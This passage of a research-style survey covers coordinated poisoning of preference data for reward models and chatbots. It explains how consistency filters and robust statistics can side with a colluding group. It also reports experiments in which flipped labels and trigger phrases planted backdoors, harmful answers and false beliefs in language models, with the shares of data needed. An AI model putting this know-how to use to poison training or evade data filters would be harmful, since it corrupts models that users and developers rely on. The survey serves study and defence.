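Honest raters will often have judged some of the pairs that a group wants to falsify. HodgeRank averages their labels with the group's before it looks for cycles, so it can report a perfect fit even when the raters are sharply divided. Huber-LASSO keeps a separate row for each rater's comparison, so a disagreement about a single pair counts as part of the cyclic remainder. This reveals the conflict but doesn't show who is right.

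Suppose three poisoners and two honest raters each judge all three pairs among A, B and C. The best least-squares margin for A over C is −0.4, which differs from the honest labels by 2.4 and from the poisoners' labels by 1.6, so the honest raters look worse. With three honest raters and two poisoners, the margin is +0.4 and the two errors are swapped, so in both cases the side with fewer people has the larger errors.

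Honest corrections can be much rarer than that. Suppose five group members label all three pairs, and one expert labels only A and C, correctly putting A two points ahead. The group's 15 comparisons fit together perfectly, so the expert's comparison, the only true one, causes the only inconsistency in the data.

When λ is zero, Huber-LASSO becomes a least-absolute-error fit, which finds the scores with the smallest total absolute error. Here, those are exactly the group's scores. Moving the margin between A and C one point toward the expert would reduce the expert's error by one point but add five points of error on the group's labels for that pair, and more on the other pairs.

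| Comparison | Reported margin | Fitted margin | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B, five group members | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| B over C, five group members | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| A over C, five group members | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| A over C, expert | 2 | −2 | 4 |

The true scores would miss the labels of each of the group's five members by 2, 2 and 4. That adds up to 40, which is ten times the total for the false scores.

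Setting λ to 1 moves the fitted margin for A over C only from −2 to −1.87, and Huber-LASSO marks only the expert's label as an outlier. Xu and colleagues suggest dropping outliers and fitting the scores again, because the penalty on γ biases the first fit. That is sensible when the method has found the right outliers, but here it would delete the expert's correction and restore the group's scores in full.

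Statisticians have long known about this weakness. *Outlier Detection Using Nonconvex Penalized Regression* (2010) warns that Huber's method is prone to masking, where outliers hide one another, and to swamping, where they make good data look like outliers. The group's labels are a small example of masking, and the expert's are a small example of swamping. The method also handles leverage points badly. These are observations with an unusually strong pull on the fit. A comparison that is the only link between one answer and the rest is an extreme leverage point, because the scores can always move to match it exactly.

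The paper recommends other penalties on γ that can reduce these problems, but they wouldn't necessarily keep the expert's label from being treated as an error. Even a method that minimized the number of errors would select an explanation with one false label over an explanation with 15.

### Honest people can produce cycles

A cycle doesn't prove that anybody made a mistake, because people with different tastes can produce one together. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, use a classic example called the Condorcet paradox. Imagine three poems, and raters who divide into three equal camps:

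| Share of raters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | A | B | C |
| One third | B | C | A |
| One third | C | A | B |

Two thirds of the raters prefer poem A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Every rater is honest and has a transitive ranking, but the majority preferences form a cycle. Each margin is 0.69 in log-odds, and the three sum to 2.08 around the cycle. HodgeRank gives all three poems the same score and assigns the margins entirely to the cyclic part. These raters therefore do worse on the certificate than the coordinated group, whose margins summed to zero around the cycle.

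Liu, Long and colleagues prove that, if there are no ties, a reward model can match the majority preference on every pair only when those preferences contain no cycles, such as majorities preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. In a simulation that divided raters among the six possible rankings of three answers, about 6% of the divisions produced a cycle. If raters draw their rankings independently at random, the chance of at least one cycle approaches certainty as the number of answers grows. This holds even when some answers are more popular than others, as long as their popularity stays within fixed limits. Because this result concerns large sets of answers of broadly similar quality, it probably overstates the problem where developers compare only a few answers and one is plainly better.

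*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) creates the same effect in synthetic data. When types of annotator differ in a cyclic way, pooling their judgments gives preferences that don't fit the Bradley-Terry model. Jiang and colleagues had already cautioned that cycles may be "an inherent characteristic of the data", and noted that a single person weighing several criteria can produce them too.

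Some researchers now build models that keep cyclic preferences. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, give each answer an ordinary score plus a set of numbers that can represent rock-paper-scissors patterns. This improved results on RewardBench 2 modestly, by 1.23% in the example they highlight. With such a model, there is less reason to discard honest raters whose preferences form a cycle. But it offers no obvious protection against a coordinated group, whose false ranking contains no cycle and would go straight into the ordinary scores. Their method for training the language model relies on those scores first and adds the cyclic patterns later.

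## How large must a coordinated group be before a filter favours it?

In the examples with two camps of raters, the filter sided with the larger camp. A threshold of one half is right for some simple estimates, but honest raters' mistakes lower it. The threshold applies to the group's share of the comparisons on its chosen topic, so a group that supplies less than 1% of the whole dataset can be large enough.

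### The breakdown point

The breakdown point is the smallest fraction of contaminated data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far from the truth. Frank Hampel introduced the idea in his 1968 thesis and published it in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness* (1971), which defined it for very large samples. *Breakdown and Groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) gives the version that David Donoho and Peter Huber proposed in 1983 for a sample of n observations. In this version, an attacker replaces k observations with any values, and the breakdown point is the smallest k that allows unlimited error, divided by n.

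Suppose five honest raters score answer A's lead over answer C as 1.8, 1.9, 2, 2.1 and 2.2. The mean and the median are both 2. If an attacker replaces the last report with −1,000, the mean falls to about −198. However large the sample, a single false report can move the mean arbitrarily far if it is extreme enough, so the mean has a breakdown point of 1/n, which approaches zero as the sample grows.

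The median barely moves at first. It is 1.9 with one false report and 1.8 with two, and it becomes −1,000 only when the attacker controls three of the five reports. In a large sample, the attacker needs about half the observations to have this effect.

No method can withstand half the reports being false if adding 1,000 to every report adds 1,000 to its estimate. *Robustness, Breakdown Points, and 1-Dimensional Location M-Estimators*, a set of MIT lecture notes from 2003, gives a short proof. Suppose a sample has six reports, where three are near 2 and the other three are the same numbers plus 1,000. An attacker could have produced this sample from honest reports near 2 by replacing three of them, or from honest reports near 1,002 by replacing the other three. A method that could withstand three false reports would have to give answers near both 2 and 1,002 for the same data.

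When estimating a single number, limiting each observation's influence is enough to reach a breakdown point of one half. Huber (1984), in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators*, proved this for a broad class of methods that includes the penalty behind Huber-LASSO. The result applies less directly when there are many answers to score, because the score of an answer with few comparisons depends heavily on each one.

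### Filters that learn from contaminated data

Removing outliers before taking the mean may not give the same protection, because an attacker can influence what counts as an outlier if the filter decides this from the contaminated data.

Take the common rule of removing anything more than three standard deviations from the mean. Suppose the honest values are all close to zero and a share ε of the values are false and equal to some large number L. The mean is then about εL and the standard deviation about L√(ε(1 − ε)), so the distance from the mean to the false values, in standard deviations, is

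(L − εL) / (L√(ε(1 − ε))) = √((1 − ε)/ε)

L cancels out, so the size of the lie doesn't matter. When 5% of the values are false, they are 4.4 standard deviations from the mean, and the rule removes them. At 15%, they are 2.4 standard deviations away, and the rule keeps them all. The threshold is 10%, far below the median's.

Hampel (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, recalls being surprised that the breakdown point alone could explain why various rejection rules had performed so badly. The problem can get worse when each observation consists of several numbers. Donoho and Gasko (1992), in *Breakdown Properties of Location Estimates Based on Halfspace Depth and Projected Outlyingness*, found that various methods that reject apparent outliers and average the rest have breakdown points of at most 1/(d + 1) in d dimensions, which is 10% in nine dimensions.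 This result concerns averages and doesn't set a limit for reward models, but it is a reason not to assume that a filter will keep working until the attacker has half the data.

A rule that compares each value's distance from the median with the typical distance can resist a coordinated group until it makes up half the raters, because a minority can't move the median or the typical distance very far. Past one half, the rule fails abruptly. If six of ten raters coordinate to report −2 and the four honest raters report about 2, the median is −2 and the typical distance from it is zero, so the rule discards all four honest raters.

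The same thing can happen with preference labels. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 comparisons of A and C, of which 450 come from a coordinated group that always picks C. The other 550 come from honest raters, who pick A 88% of the time, giving 484 votes for A and 66 for C. C leads by 516 to 484. A filter that keeps only labels matching the majority will keep all 516 votes for C and none for A, even though the group supplied less than half the labels.

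### Honest mistakes lower the threshold

The group in that example won with 45% because honest raters made mistakes in its favor. The classic breakdown point doesn't capture this, since it measures only how much of the data must be corrupted to push an estimate to infinity. Davies and Gather show that a high breakdown point can mean little for logistic regression, the method used to fit Bradley-Terry scores. A method that ignores the data and gives every answer a score of zero has a perfect breakdown point of 1, because its scores always stay finite. They also describe a more sensible method, which penalizes large scores and has a breakdown point of 1 − k/n for n observations and k features. With 1,000 comparisons and ten features, that is 99%, but an attacker could reverse the ranking by corrupting a much smaller share of the comparisons.

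*Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis* (2023) uses a more suitable measure called the breakdown function, which is the smallest attack budget that changes the outcome by at least a chosen amount. For preferences, the natural amount to choose is a reversal of the order of two answers. If honest raters pick the better answer with probability q and the group always picks the worse one, the better answer loses its majority when (1 − p)q falls below one half, where p is the group's share of the comparisons. The group therefore needs a share of more than

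p = 1 − 1/(2q)

| Gap between the true scores | Honest raters who pick the better answer | Share the group needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 20% |
| 1 | 73% | 32% |
| 2 | 88% | 43% |
| 4 | 98% | 49% |

Reversing a close call takes a much smaller group, and attacks on rankings often target items that are close together, according to the same paper. Reversing a close call also tends to do less harm, because the two answers are of similar quality. To make the model recommend antibiotics for colds, an attacker has to overcome a two-point gap, which takes 43%.

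This group is somewhat detectable because its members always agree, while honest raters sometimes disagree. A more careful group could vary its answers as honest raters do, but the closer the imitation, the larger the group must be. *Adversarial Top-K Ranking* (2016) studies a model in which faithful raters follow the Bradley-Terry probabilities and adversarial raters follow the opposite probabilities. Where a faithful rater picks A over B 73% of the time, an adversarial one picks B 73% of the time. This makes the adversarial raters as noisy as the honest ones, but they must supply more than half the comparisons to reverse a pair, however large or small the gap between the two items.

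### A small share of the data can be most of a topic

These shares are percentages of the comparisons that bear on the answers under attack. Suppose a dataset of 100,000 comparisons includes 500 false ones, a contamination fraction of 0.5%. If all 500 concern antibiotics and colds, and honest raters supplied only 400 comparisons on that subject, the group supplied 56% of the 900 comparisons on it.

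The table shows the effect 500 comparisons can have in slices of different sizes if the answers in each pair are one point apart, honest raters make mistakes at the usual rate, and the group always lies.

| Honest comparisons in the slice | Group's share of the slice | Labels favoring the worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 56% | 68% |
| 1,000 | 33% | 51% |
| 5,000 | 9% | 34% |
| 99,500 (the whole dataset) | 0.5% | 27% |

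In the last row, the group moves the result less than half a percentage point from the 26.9% that honest mistakes alone would produce. A developer who measured contamination across the whole dataset would see almost no change, even though the majority on one topic had reversed. The group reverses the majority in any slice with fewer than about 1,080 honest comparisons.

Nobody knows in advance how large the slice is. Because a reward model uses the same parameters for every topic, honest comparisons about antiviral drugs may or may not also count against the group. A developer's prompt categories are only a rough guide to the slice's size.

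Some robustness proofs don't cover a group that falsifies every comparison involving one answer. *CURATRON* (2024) presents a method that recovers a good Bradley-Terry ranking even if an adversary has corrupted some of the win rates between pairs of answers, as long as the corrupted win rates are sparse. For n answers, the stated limit is n/(1024μ²), where μ depends on the true scores. Such a group corrupts about n win rates, which is about a thousand times the limit if μ is 1. A larger μ makes the limit stricter.

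### Capturing a panel of raters

Many developers have several people judge each pair and keep the majority verdict. Suppose a group makes up a share p of the raters, and the developer assigns three raters to each pair at random. The chance that exactly two of them belong to the group is 3p²(1 − p), and the chance that all three do is p³. The group therefore holds a majority with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

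| Group's share of the raters | Majority on a panel of three | Majority on a panel of five |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

Panels work well against small groups. In a dataset of 40,000 pairs, about the size of the one NVIDIA gathered, a group with 10% of the raters would have a majority on about 1,120 panels of three. It couldn't choose which ones, so they would be scattered across every topic. With panels of five, the number would fall to about 340.

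The group's influence is considerably larger than 2.8% or 10.4%, because these figures count only the panels it controls outright. It can also win a panel on which it has one member if an honest rater makes a mistake. For two answers one point apart, a panel of three honest raters returns the wrong verdict 18% of the time. When the group makes up 10% of raters, that rises to 27%, and at 20% it rises to 37%. Most verdicts are still right, so a reward model that sees many such pairs can learn the true preference.

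A filter based on agreement can add to a coordinated group's effect. If three members of the group sat on a panel of five and gave identical grades, NVIDIA's rule of keeping the three closest judgments would drop both honest ones, and the remaining grades would agree perfectly.

The relevant value of p is the group's share of the people who might receive a given task. Twelve accounts are a negligible part of a workforce of 6,400. But if the developer sends medical questions in Polish to only 40 qualified raters, and the 12 accounts are among them, the group makes up 30% of that pool and will capture about 21% of its three-rater panels.

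Random assignment keeps these numbers low. If raters can choose their tasks from a shared list, two accounts can pick the same pairs and form a majority on every panel of three they join. If tasks are assigned randomly in a workforce of 6,400, the chance that a given panel includes both accounts is about one in seven million.

### Why ratings alone can't identify the honest raters

So far, filters have favoured the group when it outnumbered honest raters or profited from their mistakes. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) explains why the group need not leave any other trace of dishonesty, such as odd patterns of agreement, once honest raters are a minority. The paper assumes that a known fraction α of the raters is reliable, and that the others can collude and know exactly how the reliable ones behave.

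Suppose 40 of 100 raters are honest. Another 40 behave as honest raters would if answers A and C were swapped, so they pick C over A 88% of the time, C over B 73% of the time and B over A 73% of the time. The two camps have the same rate of cycles and level of internal agreement, because they differ only in which answer is called A and which C. Any statistic that ignores the content of the answers will have the same expected value for both camps. A filter that relies on such statistics can choose between them only by chance.

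This is the same argument that limits the breakdown point to one half, except that the attacker now copies the honest ratings and permutes the items, rather than copying the honest values and shifting them by 1,000. If honest raters are 30% of the total, colluders can form two groups of the same size, each copying the honest ratings with a different permutation, and the developer faces three equally plausible camps.

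When more than half the raters on the topic in question are honest, the developer can pick out the true camp by its size.

The argument applies only when a filter has nothing but ratings to go on. Anyone who reads the answers and knows some medicine can tell which camp is right about antibiotics, and Steinhardt and colleagues break the symmetry with a small number of their own ratings. The argument also describes the worst case. Real colluders may fail to copy honest mistakes at the right rates, which may leave traces that a filter can use.

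Steinhardt and colleagues also show that a minority of reliable raters is still useful. Reliable raters roughly agree on which items are better, so if they make up at least a fraction α of n raters, they form a cluster of at least αn people. At most 1/α separate clusters of that size can exist, so with 30% reliable raters, the developer has at most three candidate clusters. The number of ratings that the method's guarantee requires from each rater grows with 1/α³, so it rises eightfold when the reliable share falls from half to a quarter.

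Finding the clusters is hard because two raters picked at random will usually have rated no items in common. The method fills in the missing ratings from patterns across the whole dataset, which gives colluders some influence over the values it fills in for honest raters. The proof limits that influence, but it assumes that reliable raters make independent errors, which would be false if many honest people shared a misconception.

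### Returning several candidate answers

Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, develop the same idea for a wide range of estimation problems. In list-decodable learning, an efficient algorithm returns at most m answers, at least one of which is guaranteed to be within a stated error of the truth. Ideally, m is no more than about 1/α, where α is the fraction of the data that is genuine.

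False data that resemble the genuine data can shift the answer only a little, while very different data form a cluster of their own, which the algorithm can give a separate place on its list of candidate answers. For estimating a mean, Charikar and colleagues prove that the best entry on the list has an error of roughly σ/√α, where σ measures the spread of the genuine data and α is the fraction of the data that is genuine. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the error is about 2σ when a quarter of the data is genuine and about 10σ when only 1% is.

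An ordinary consistency filter has to keep one camp's data and discard the other's. A list-decodable method applied to the antibiotics data might return two reward models, one that ranks A first and one that ranks C first. The developer would still have to choose between them, but would know that the data support two incompatible rankings and where they differ, so a person could check a few of those pairs.

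One drawback is that honest groups with different tastes will also produce separate entries, and a large dataset could contain disagreements on thousands of topics. The proofs cover convex problems, where training can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. Fitting Bradley-Terry scores to a fixed set of features is convex, but training a neural network is not.

### What theory guarantees for RLHF

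*A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) studies how much a model can lose when it is trained on partly false preferences. It assumes that an answer's true score is a weighted sum of fixed features. An adversary inspects the whole dataset and then chooses the labels for up to a fraction ε of the comparisons, so the theory covers coordinated groups as well as random noise. The loss is the difference in average true score between the trained model's answers and those of a good reference model.

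Without constants and some factors that depend on the features, their two bounds for RLHF on n comparisons are

loss ≤ √ε + √(d/n), in general

loss ≤ ε/ξ + 1/(ξ√n), with uniform coverage

Here d is the number of features. Uniform coverage means the comparisons test every combination of features to at least some minimum degree, which ξ measures. As with R3M, more data shrinks the second term in each bound but doesn't shrink the first unless the contamination fraction also falls.

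Coverage also affects how quickly the loss can grow as the false share rises. Halving the false share halves the first term of the bound under uniform coverage, but in the general bound the false share must fall to a quarter of its value to halve that term.

A simple case shows how ξ relates to local contamination. Suppose each topic has a single feature of its own, which differs by one unit between the two answers in every comparison on that topic. Then ξ is the share of the dataset in the smallest topic. In the antibiotics example, the smallest topic has 900 of 100,000 comparisons, so ξ is 0.009. The contamination fraction ε is 0.005, so ε/ξ is 0.56, which is the group's share of that topic's comparisons. The bound allows for an attacker who puts every false label in the least covered part of the data.

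The general bound doesn't require uniform coverage, but the data must still cover the ways in which the reference model's answers differ from a baseline. The bound also relies on a cautious form of RLHF that judges a language model by its worst score among all the reward models that fit the data reasonably well. DPO has no such step, so Zhou and colleagues' guarantee for it needs the data to cover every model that training could produce, which is a much stronger requirement. The theory therefore offers DPO less protection when coverage is patchy, though this doesn't prove that DPO is easier to poison in practice.

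These bounds are more useful for showing how the loss scales than for estimating its size. Both contain a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the scores. If scores can run from −5 to 5, the factor is about 150. With 100 features, ξ can be at most 0.01. If the unspecified constant is 1 and the contamination fraction is 0.5%, the first term in the second bound is then at least 150 × 0.005 / 0.01 = 75. The largest possible loss on this scale is 10, so the bound is uninformative here. Zhou and colleagues note that the exponential factor appears in nearly all existing results of this kind, and that an earlier proof left it out by mistake.

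Weng, He and Zhou (2025), in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment*, prove that existing algorithms for fixed datasets tolerate corruption better than earlier analyses showed, and they give the first such results for algorithms that collect new preferences during training. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, extend the theory to several interacting agents, each with its own preferences. They find the same split, with the loss growing almost in proportion to ε when the data cover all features and with √ε when coverage is narrower.

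For the case with full coverage, Nika and colleagues estimate the scores by trimmed maximum likelihood, which searches for the scores and the subset of comparisons that fit each other best and leaves out the rest. This consistency filter has a proven guarantee, but the proof requires the contamination fraction to be small compared with the coverage of every feature, and the scores to be linear in known features. A group that dominates one topic breaks the first condition. Nika and colleagues know of no robust estimation method with guarantees for more general models, so for neural reward models the size of a dangerous group has to be determined by experiment.

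## Have coordinated poisons survived filtering in experiments?

Coordinated poison has passed data filters in several experiments. In the founding result, *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) attacked classifiers, programs that sort items into classes such as spam and ordinary email. These classifiers were much simpler than the models behind chatbots. The attacker could add false examples equal to 3% of the training data, and a filter then removed the most suspicious 5% of each class before training. On emails from the company Enron, where 3% is about 124 messages, the classifier's error rate rose from 3% to 24%. On IMDB film reviews, which the classifier had to sort into positive and negative, it rose from 12% to 29%.

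### False examples that make one another look normal

Koh and colleagues tested five filters and counted an attack as successful only if it raised the error rate against all of them. Two measure how far an example lies from the average of its class, one in all directions and the other only along the line between the two class averages. Another trains a classifier on all the data, poison included, and removes the examples that fit worst. Of the last two, one removes examples that don't follow the main patterns of variation in the data, and the other removes examples that are far from their fifth-nearest neighbor.

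All five filters estimate what a normal example looks like from the contaminated data. The attack exploits this by placing false examples close together. A dozen near-copies are one another's nearest neighbors, so the neighbor filter accepts them however far they are from everything else. Clustering also helps against the filter that removes badly fitting examples. Fitting a whole cluster lowers a classifier's total penalty more than fitting one stray example does, and once the classifier fits the cluster, those examples no longer look suspicious.

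The filters that use class averages are harder to fool in this way, because 3% of the data can't move an average very far. Koh and colleagues attacked these filters by treating the cutoff as a constraint and searching for the most damaging examples that the filter would still accept. An attacker can also cluster these examples without losing much. The researchers proved that for two common kinds of linear classifier, copies of two examples, one in each class, can do anything that a varied set can do. The proof assumes that the filter's rule stays fixed and that any blend of two acceptable examples is also acceptable.

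These filters stopped all the attacks that other researchers had designed without a filter in mind. A developer who tested a filter only on those attacks would have thought it worked well.

The filters withstood the first version of the attack on one dataset, where the task was to tell handwritten ones from sevens. The attack barely changed the error rate. The same three researchers had already proved that the two distance filters limit the damage on that dataset when there is little poison. The attacker in these experiments also knew the honest training data, the test data and the developer's training procedure.

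This setting resembles preference learning in that fitting Bradley-Terry scores to fixed features is a form of logistic regression, one of the two kinds of classifier that the two-example proof covers. The proof therefore seems to apply to a simple reward model if the attacker can supply whole answers along with the labels, but modern reward models aren't linear. A rater who works through an assigned queue also has much less freedom than such an attacker, because the rater can choose only the labels. Some of the false emails would also have looked odd to a human reader, because the attack adjusted word counts and didn't have to produce grammatical messages.

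None of the five filters compares raters. The closest parallel is the neighbor filter, which accepts an example if enough others are near it, much as an agreement filter accepts a rater if enough others agree. Koh and colleagues also excluded attacks that trick the filter into discarding good data, so their results cover only false data that get past it.

### Reversed labels in preference data

Wu and colleagues studied an attacker who can only reverse existing preference labels. Their most striking result came from a dataset of about 30,000 comparisons, in which the labels record which of two answers is less harmful. The attacker tried to make the reward model score a target answer above the others. The target was the answer that a reward model trained on clean data had scored lowest, a choice meant to make the attack as hard as possible.

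Reversing 0.3% of the labels, or about 90, made the target outrank every answer in the comparison sample. The attack worked just as well at pushing the best answer to the bottom. The reward model's overall accuracy hardly changed. The attacker knew the whole dataset and reversed labels on answers that resembled the target.

The researchers ran this experiment only once because of its cost. The dataset also made the attack easier. According to Wu and colleagues, the same prompts and answers recur many times in it, so there were many examples similar to the target whose labels could be reversed. Ninety labels may have been a large share of the comparisons that mattered for that answer. Other tasks took far more labels. On product reviews, complete success required 5% of the labels, and in two of three simulated robot tasks, the attack succeeded only slightly more than half the time with 10%.

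Wu and colleagues then tried three defences on the safety dataset, and none had a significant effect. The first removes comparisons with statistically unusual features. The second trains a reward model, removes the comparisons with the highest penalties, and trains again. The third, called ALIBI, adds random noise to the data and then corrects for it. The researchers gave the second defence an advantage by setting it to remove one and a half times as many comparisons as the attacker had reversed, since no real developer would know how many that was.

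ALIBI did better on some other tasks. With 10% of the product-review labels reversed, it cut the success rate from 100% to about 60% for promoting an item and about 40% for demoting one.

The penalty filter's failure fits the earlier argument about false labels that follow a rule. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, where they ranked comparisons by penalty and checked where the poisoned ones fell.

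They used about 42,500 comparisons that the company Anthropic had collected to make chatbots less harmful. In their main attack, the attacker adds a fixed phrase, called a trigger, to the end of some prompts and reverses the labels on those comparisons. The aim is to give the model a backdoor, so that it behaves normally until a user includes the trigger and then gives harmful answers to any request. The attacker can pick the comparisons at random, or can first train a model on clean data and choose the pairs where that model most strongly favors the honest label.

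Choosing which comparisons to poison, rather than poisoning at random, greatly reduced the number needed for a similar effect. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. When the attacker chose 0.5% of the comparisons (about 212), Llama 2 7B's answers averaged 3.42 with the trigger present. Poisoning 4% at random gave almost the same score, 3.43. But choosing well requires access to a model like the target. The most useful comparisons for Llama 2 were almost entirely different from those for the other two models in the study.

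Pathmanathan and colleagues tested several filters on data with 5% poison. The false comparisons couldn't be separated from the rest by unusual features or by the size and direction of the changes each comparison caused in training. Removing the tenth of the data with the highest penalties left most of the poison in.

Pathmanathan and colleagues got better results with the opposite filter, which removed the comparisons with the *lowest* penalties. It caught about 60% of the poison that the attacker had chosen with a clean model. Many of these false labels were apparently easier for the trained model to learn than ordinary ones. A filter that keeps low-penalty labels, as collaborative reward modeling does, might therefore keep this kind of poison and drop honest comparisons instead.

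Removing low-penalty labels isn't a good general defence, though, because it didn't work on poison that the attacker had chosen at random or by another method. Even against the kind it did catch, the benefit would be limited. If the filter removes 10 comparisons in every 100 and catches 60% of the five false ones, two false comparisons remain among 90, or 2.2%. In the model used for this test, 1% poison had produced about three quarters of the effect of 4%.

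### Topics where no honest rater disagrees

The attack required reversing many more labels without a trigger. To make a model more harmful in general, Pathmanathan and colleagues had to reverse 25% of the labels even when they chose the comparisons carefully, which only matched the effect of reversing 50% at random. They call 25% impractical in the real world.

The likely reason is that honest raters never see prompts with the secret trigger phrase, so every comparison containing it is false and no honest label directly contradicts the poison. An attacker who wants harmful answers to ordinary prompts has to compete with tens of thousands of honest comparisons. The low figures for triggered attacks therefore show what a group can do on a topic that no honest rater labels. They are weaker evidence about antibiotics and colds, where honest raters would often have judged the same answers.

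An attacker can also find an empty topic without a trigger. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who, as an ordinary user, can write prompts and rate the chatbot's answers but can't see or edit the training data. The attacker asks the chatbot to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and gives a thumbs-up when it picks the false one. The researchers then trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 2,000 ratings, 10% of them from the attacker.

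Before the attack, the model chose false statements about invented things, such as an animal called a wag, over true ones 5% of the time. Afterwards it did so 51% of the time, or 65% if the attacker's prompts had also included the question the researchers later asked. The model's score on a general knowledge test stayed about the same.

In another experiment, the attacker spread false financial news. A hundred false ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones led the model to choose the false headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% without them. Hillel and colleagues conclude that success depends mainly on the number of false ratings rather than their share of the data. They suggest that the false ratings all push the model in one direction, while the ordinary ones mostly concern other matters and don't counteract them.

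That conclusion seems to conflict with a 2025 theoretical result by Nika and colleagues. As Yang and colleagues summarize it, the number of false comparisons an attacker must add to a preference dataset grows in proportion to the dataset's size. An attack that takes 100 false comparisons in a dataset of 10,000 would therefore take 1,000 in a dataset of 100,000. The two findings may describe different situations. The attacker needs more false comparisons as honest data on the targeted topic accumulate, but a fixed number may be enough if the new data are about something else. The ordinary ratings in *LLM Hypnosis* came from a general-purpose dataset, which probably contained very little about the attacker's chosen headlines and nothing about wags.

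Those high success rates also come from multiple-choice questions. On open questions, the model usually didn't repeat the false facts. With 10,000 ratings, half of them false, they appeared in only 16% of its answers. Insecure programming code was an exception, appearing in 60% of the model's solutions when only 10% of the data was poisoned, perhaps because the model could already write such code and training only had to make it more likely. Most of these experiments used a training method for single ratings. With DPO, which trains on pairs of responses, the researchers report effects of only 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones.

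Hillel and colleagues didn't filter the ratings given to their model. Each rating concerned a different conversation, so a filter that checks whether raters agree would have had little to compare anyway.

### Planning the cheapest attack

A group that can reverse only a limited number of labels has to choose which ones. Yang and colleagues studied this problem for a simplified form of DPO, in which a weighted sum of fixed features determines how likely the model is to give each answer. They proved that reversing a given label always adds the same push to training, whatever the model has learned so far. The group therefore needs to find a small set of labels whose pushes add up to the change it wants.

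This leads to a condition under which no attack with K reversed labels can succeed:

(G − ε)² > B²(K + μK(K − 1))

G is the total push the attacker needs, ε is how far short of it the attack can fall, and B is the strongest push from any single label. The similarity μ runs from 0 to 1 and describes the two labels whose pushes are most nearly parallel or opposite. If μ is 0, the pushes are unrelated, and 100 reversed labels can push at most 10 times as hard as one. If μ is 1, they can all point the same way and push 100 times as hard. With a μ of 0.2, the limit is about 46 times. A small group can therefore push much harder when many comparisons test the same thing, because its false labels can reinforce one another.

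Yang and colleagues tested their search methods on small samples from a public preference dataset. They planted a set of reversed labels, calculated its effect and checked whether the methods could recover the set. In a sample of 50 comparisons, both methods found exactly the seven planted labels. After retraining on those labels, the model was about 19 times as far from the clean version as from the attacker's target. Because the planted set guaranteed a solution, the experiment shows that an attacker can find a good set of labels when one exists, but not how often one exists. The attack also reversed 14% of the labels in the sample.

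In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) start from an existing attack and look for one that flips fewer labels but has the same effect. In a reward model with fixed features, the labels affect training only through one total per feature. With 160,000 comparisons and 3,000 features, a huge number of label sets produce the same totals, so an attacker can often find one that requires fewer flips.

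They applied this to an attack that reversed 5% of labels to make chatbots write longer answers. The method reduced the number of reversed labels by 20–30% on a dataset of about 161,000 comparisons and by 8–13% on one of about 74,000. It achieved no reduction on a dataset of 3,820, which had fewer training comparisons than the models had features. Reversing fewer labels sometimes weakened the attack. For one model on the largest dataset, the increase in answer length fell from 55% to 27%.

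The robust ranking method of Xu and colleagues looks for errors only in the part of the data that no set of scores could produce. In a model with fixed features, that part also contributes nothing to the totals, so an attacker who wants to change as little as possible has a reason to leave it unchanged. If the attacker could change each label by any fraction and wanted to minimize the sum of the squared changes, this kind of check couldn't detect the best attack, as long as no label reached its limit. Real labels are all or nothing, so a practical attack would leave some inconsistencies. Kusaka and colleagues measured the size and effect of attacks but didn't test whether their smaller attacks were harder to detect.

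### From the reward model to the chatbot

Corrupting a reward model doesn't guarantee that the chatbot will change. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studies raters who write the prompts and judge the answers, as raters did for Anthropic's dataset. The malicious raters add a trigger to harmful requests and prefer the more harmful answer.

Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons reduced the reward model's accuracy from 75% to 44% on prompts with the trigger. On ordinary prompts, accuracy held up even with 10% poison, so a standard test would have missed the attack. But the attacker had to mislabel about 5% of the data for the backdoor to survive in the final chatbot. In the second stage of RLHF, the attacker no longer directly controls which answers the chatbot writes or how the reward model scores them. Less poison was enough when training ran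 longer or when the attacker targeted a single harmful topic, such as murder.

RLHF may offer some protection that DPO lacks. In Rando and Tramèr's RLHF experiments, poisoning the most harmful conversations gave almost no advantage over choosing conversations at random, but careful selection made a big difference in the DPO experiments. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that RLHF's separate reward model makes it more robust.

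The amount of protection depends on the attacker's goal. Rando and Tramèr's attacker wanted harmful answers to any request. Wu and colleagues tested a narrower goal on a chatbot, making it give one chosen answer to a prompt. The model gave that answer less than 1% of the time without an attack, 93% of the time after RLHF with 1% of labels reversed, and 99% of the time with 5% reversed. A group that only wants to change what a chatbot recommends for colds has a goal closer to the one Wu and colleagues tested.

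An attacker may also have access to more than one stage of training. Developers usually train a model on example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning, before they train it on preferences. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned the example answers, the preferences or both, and measured how often the final model complied with harmful requests that contained a trigger.

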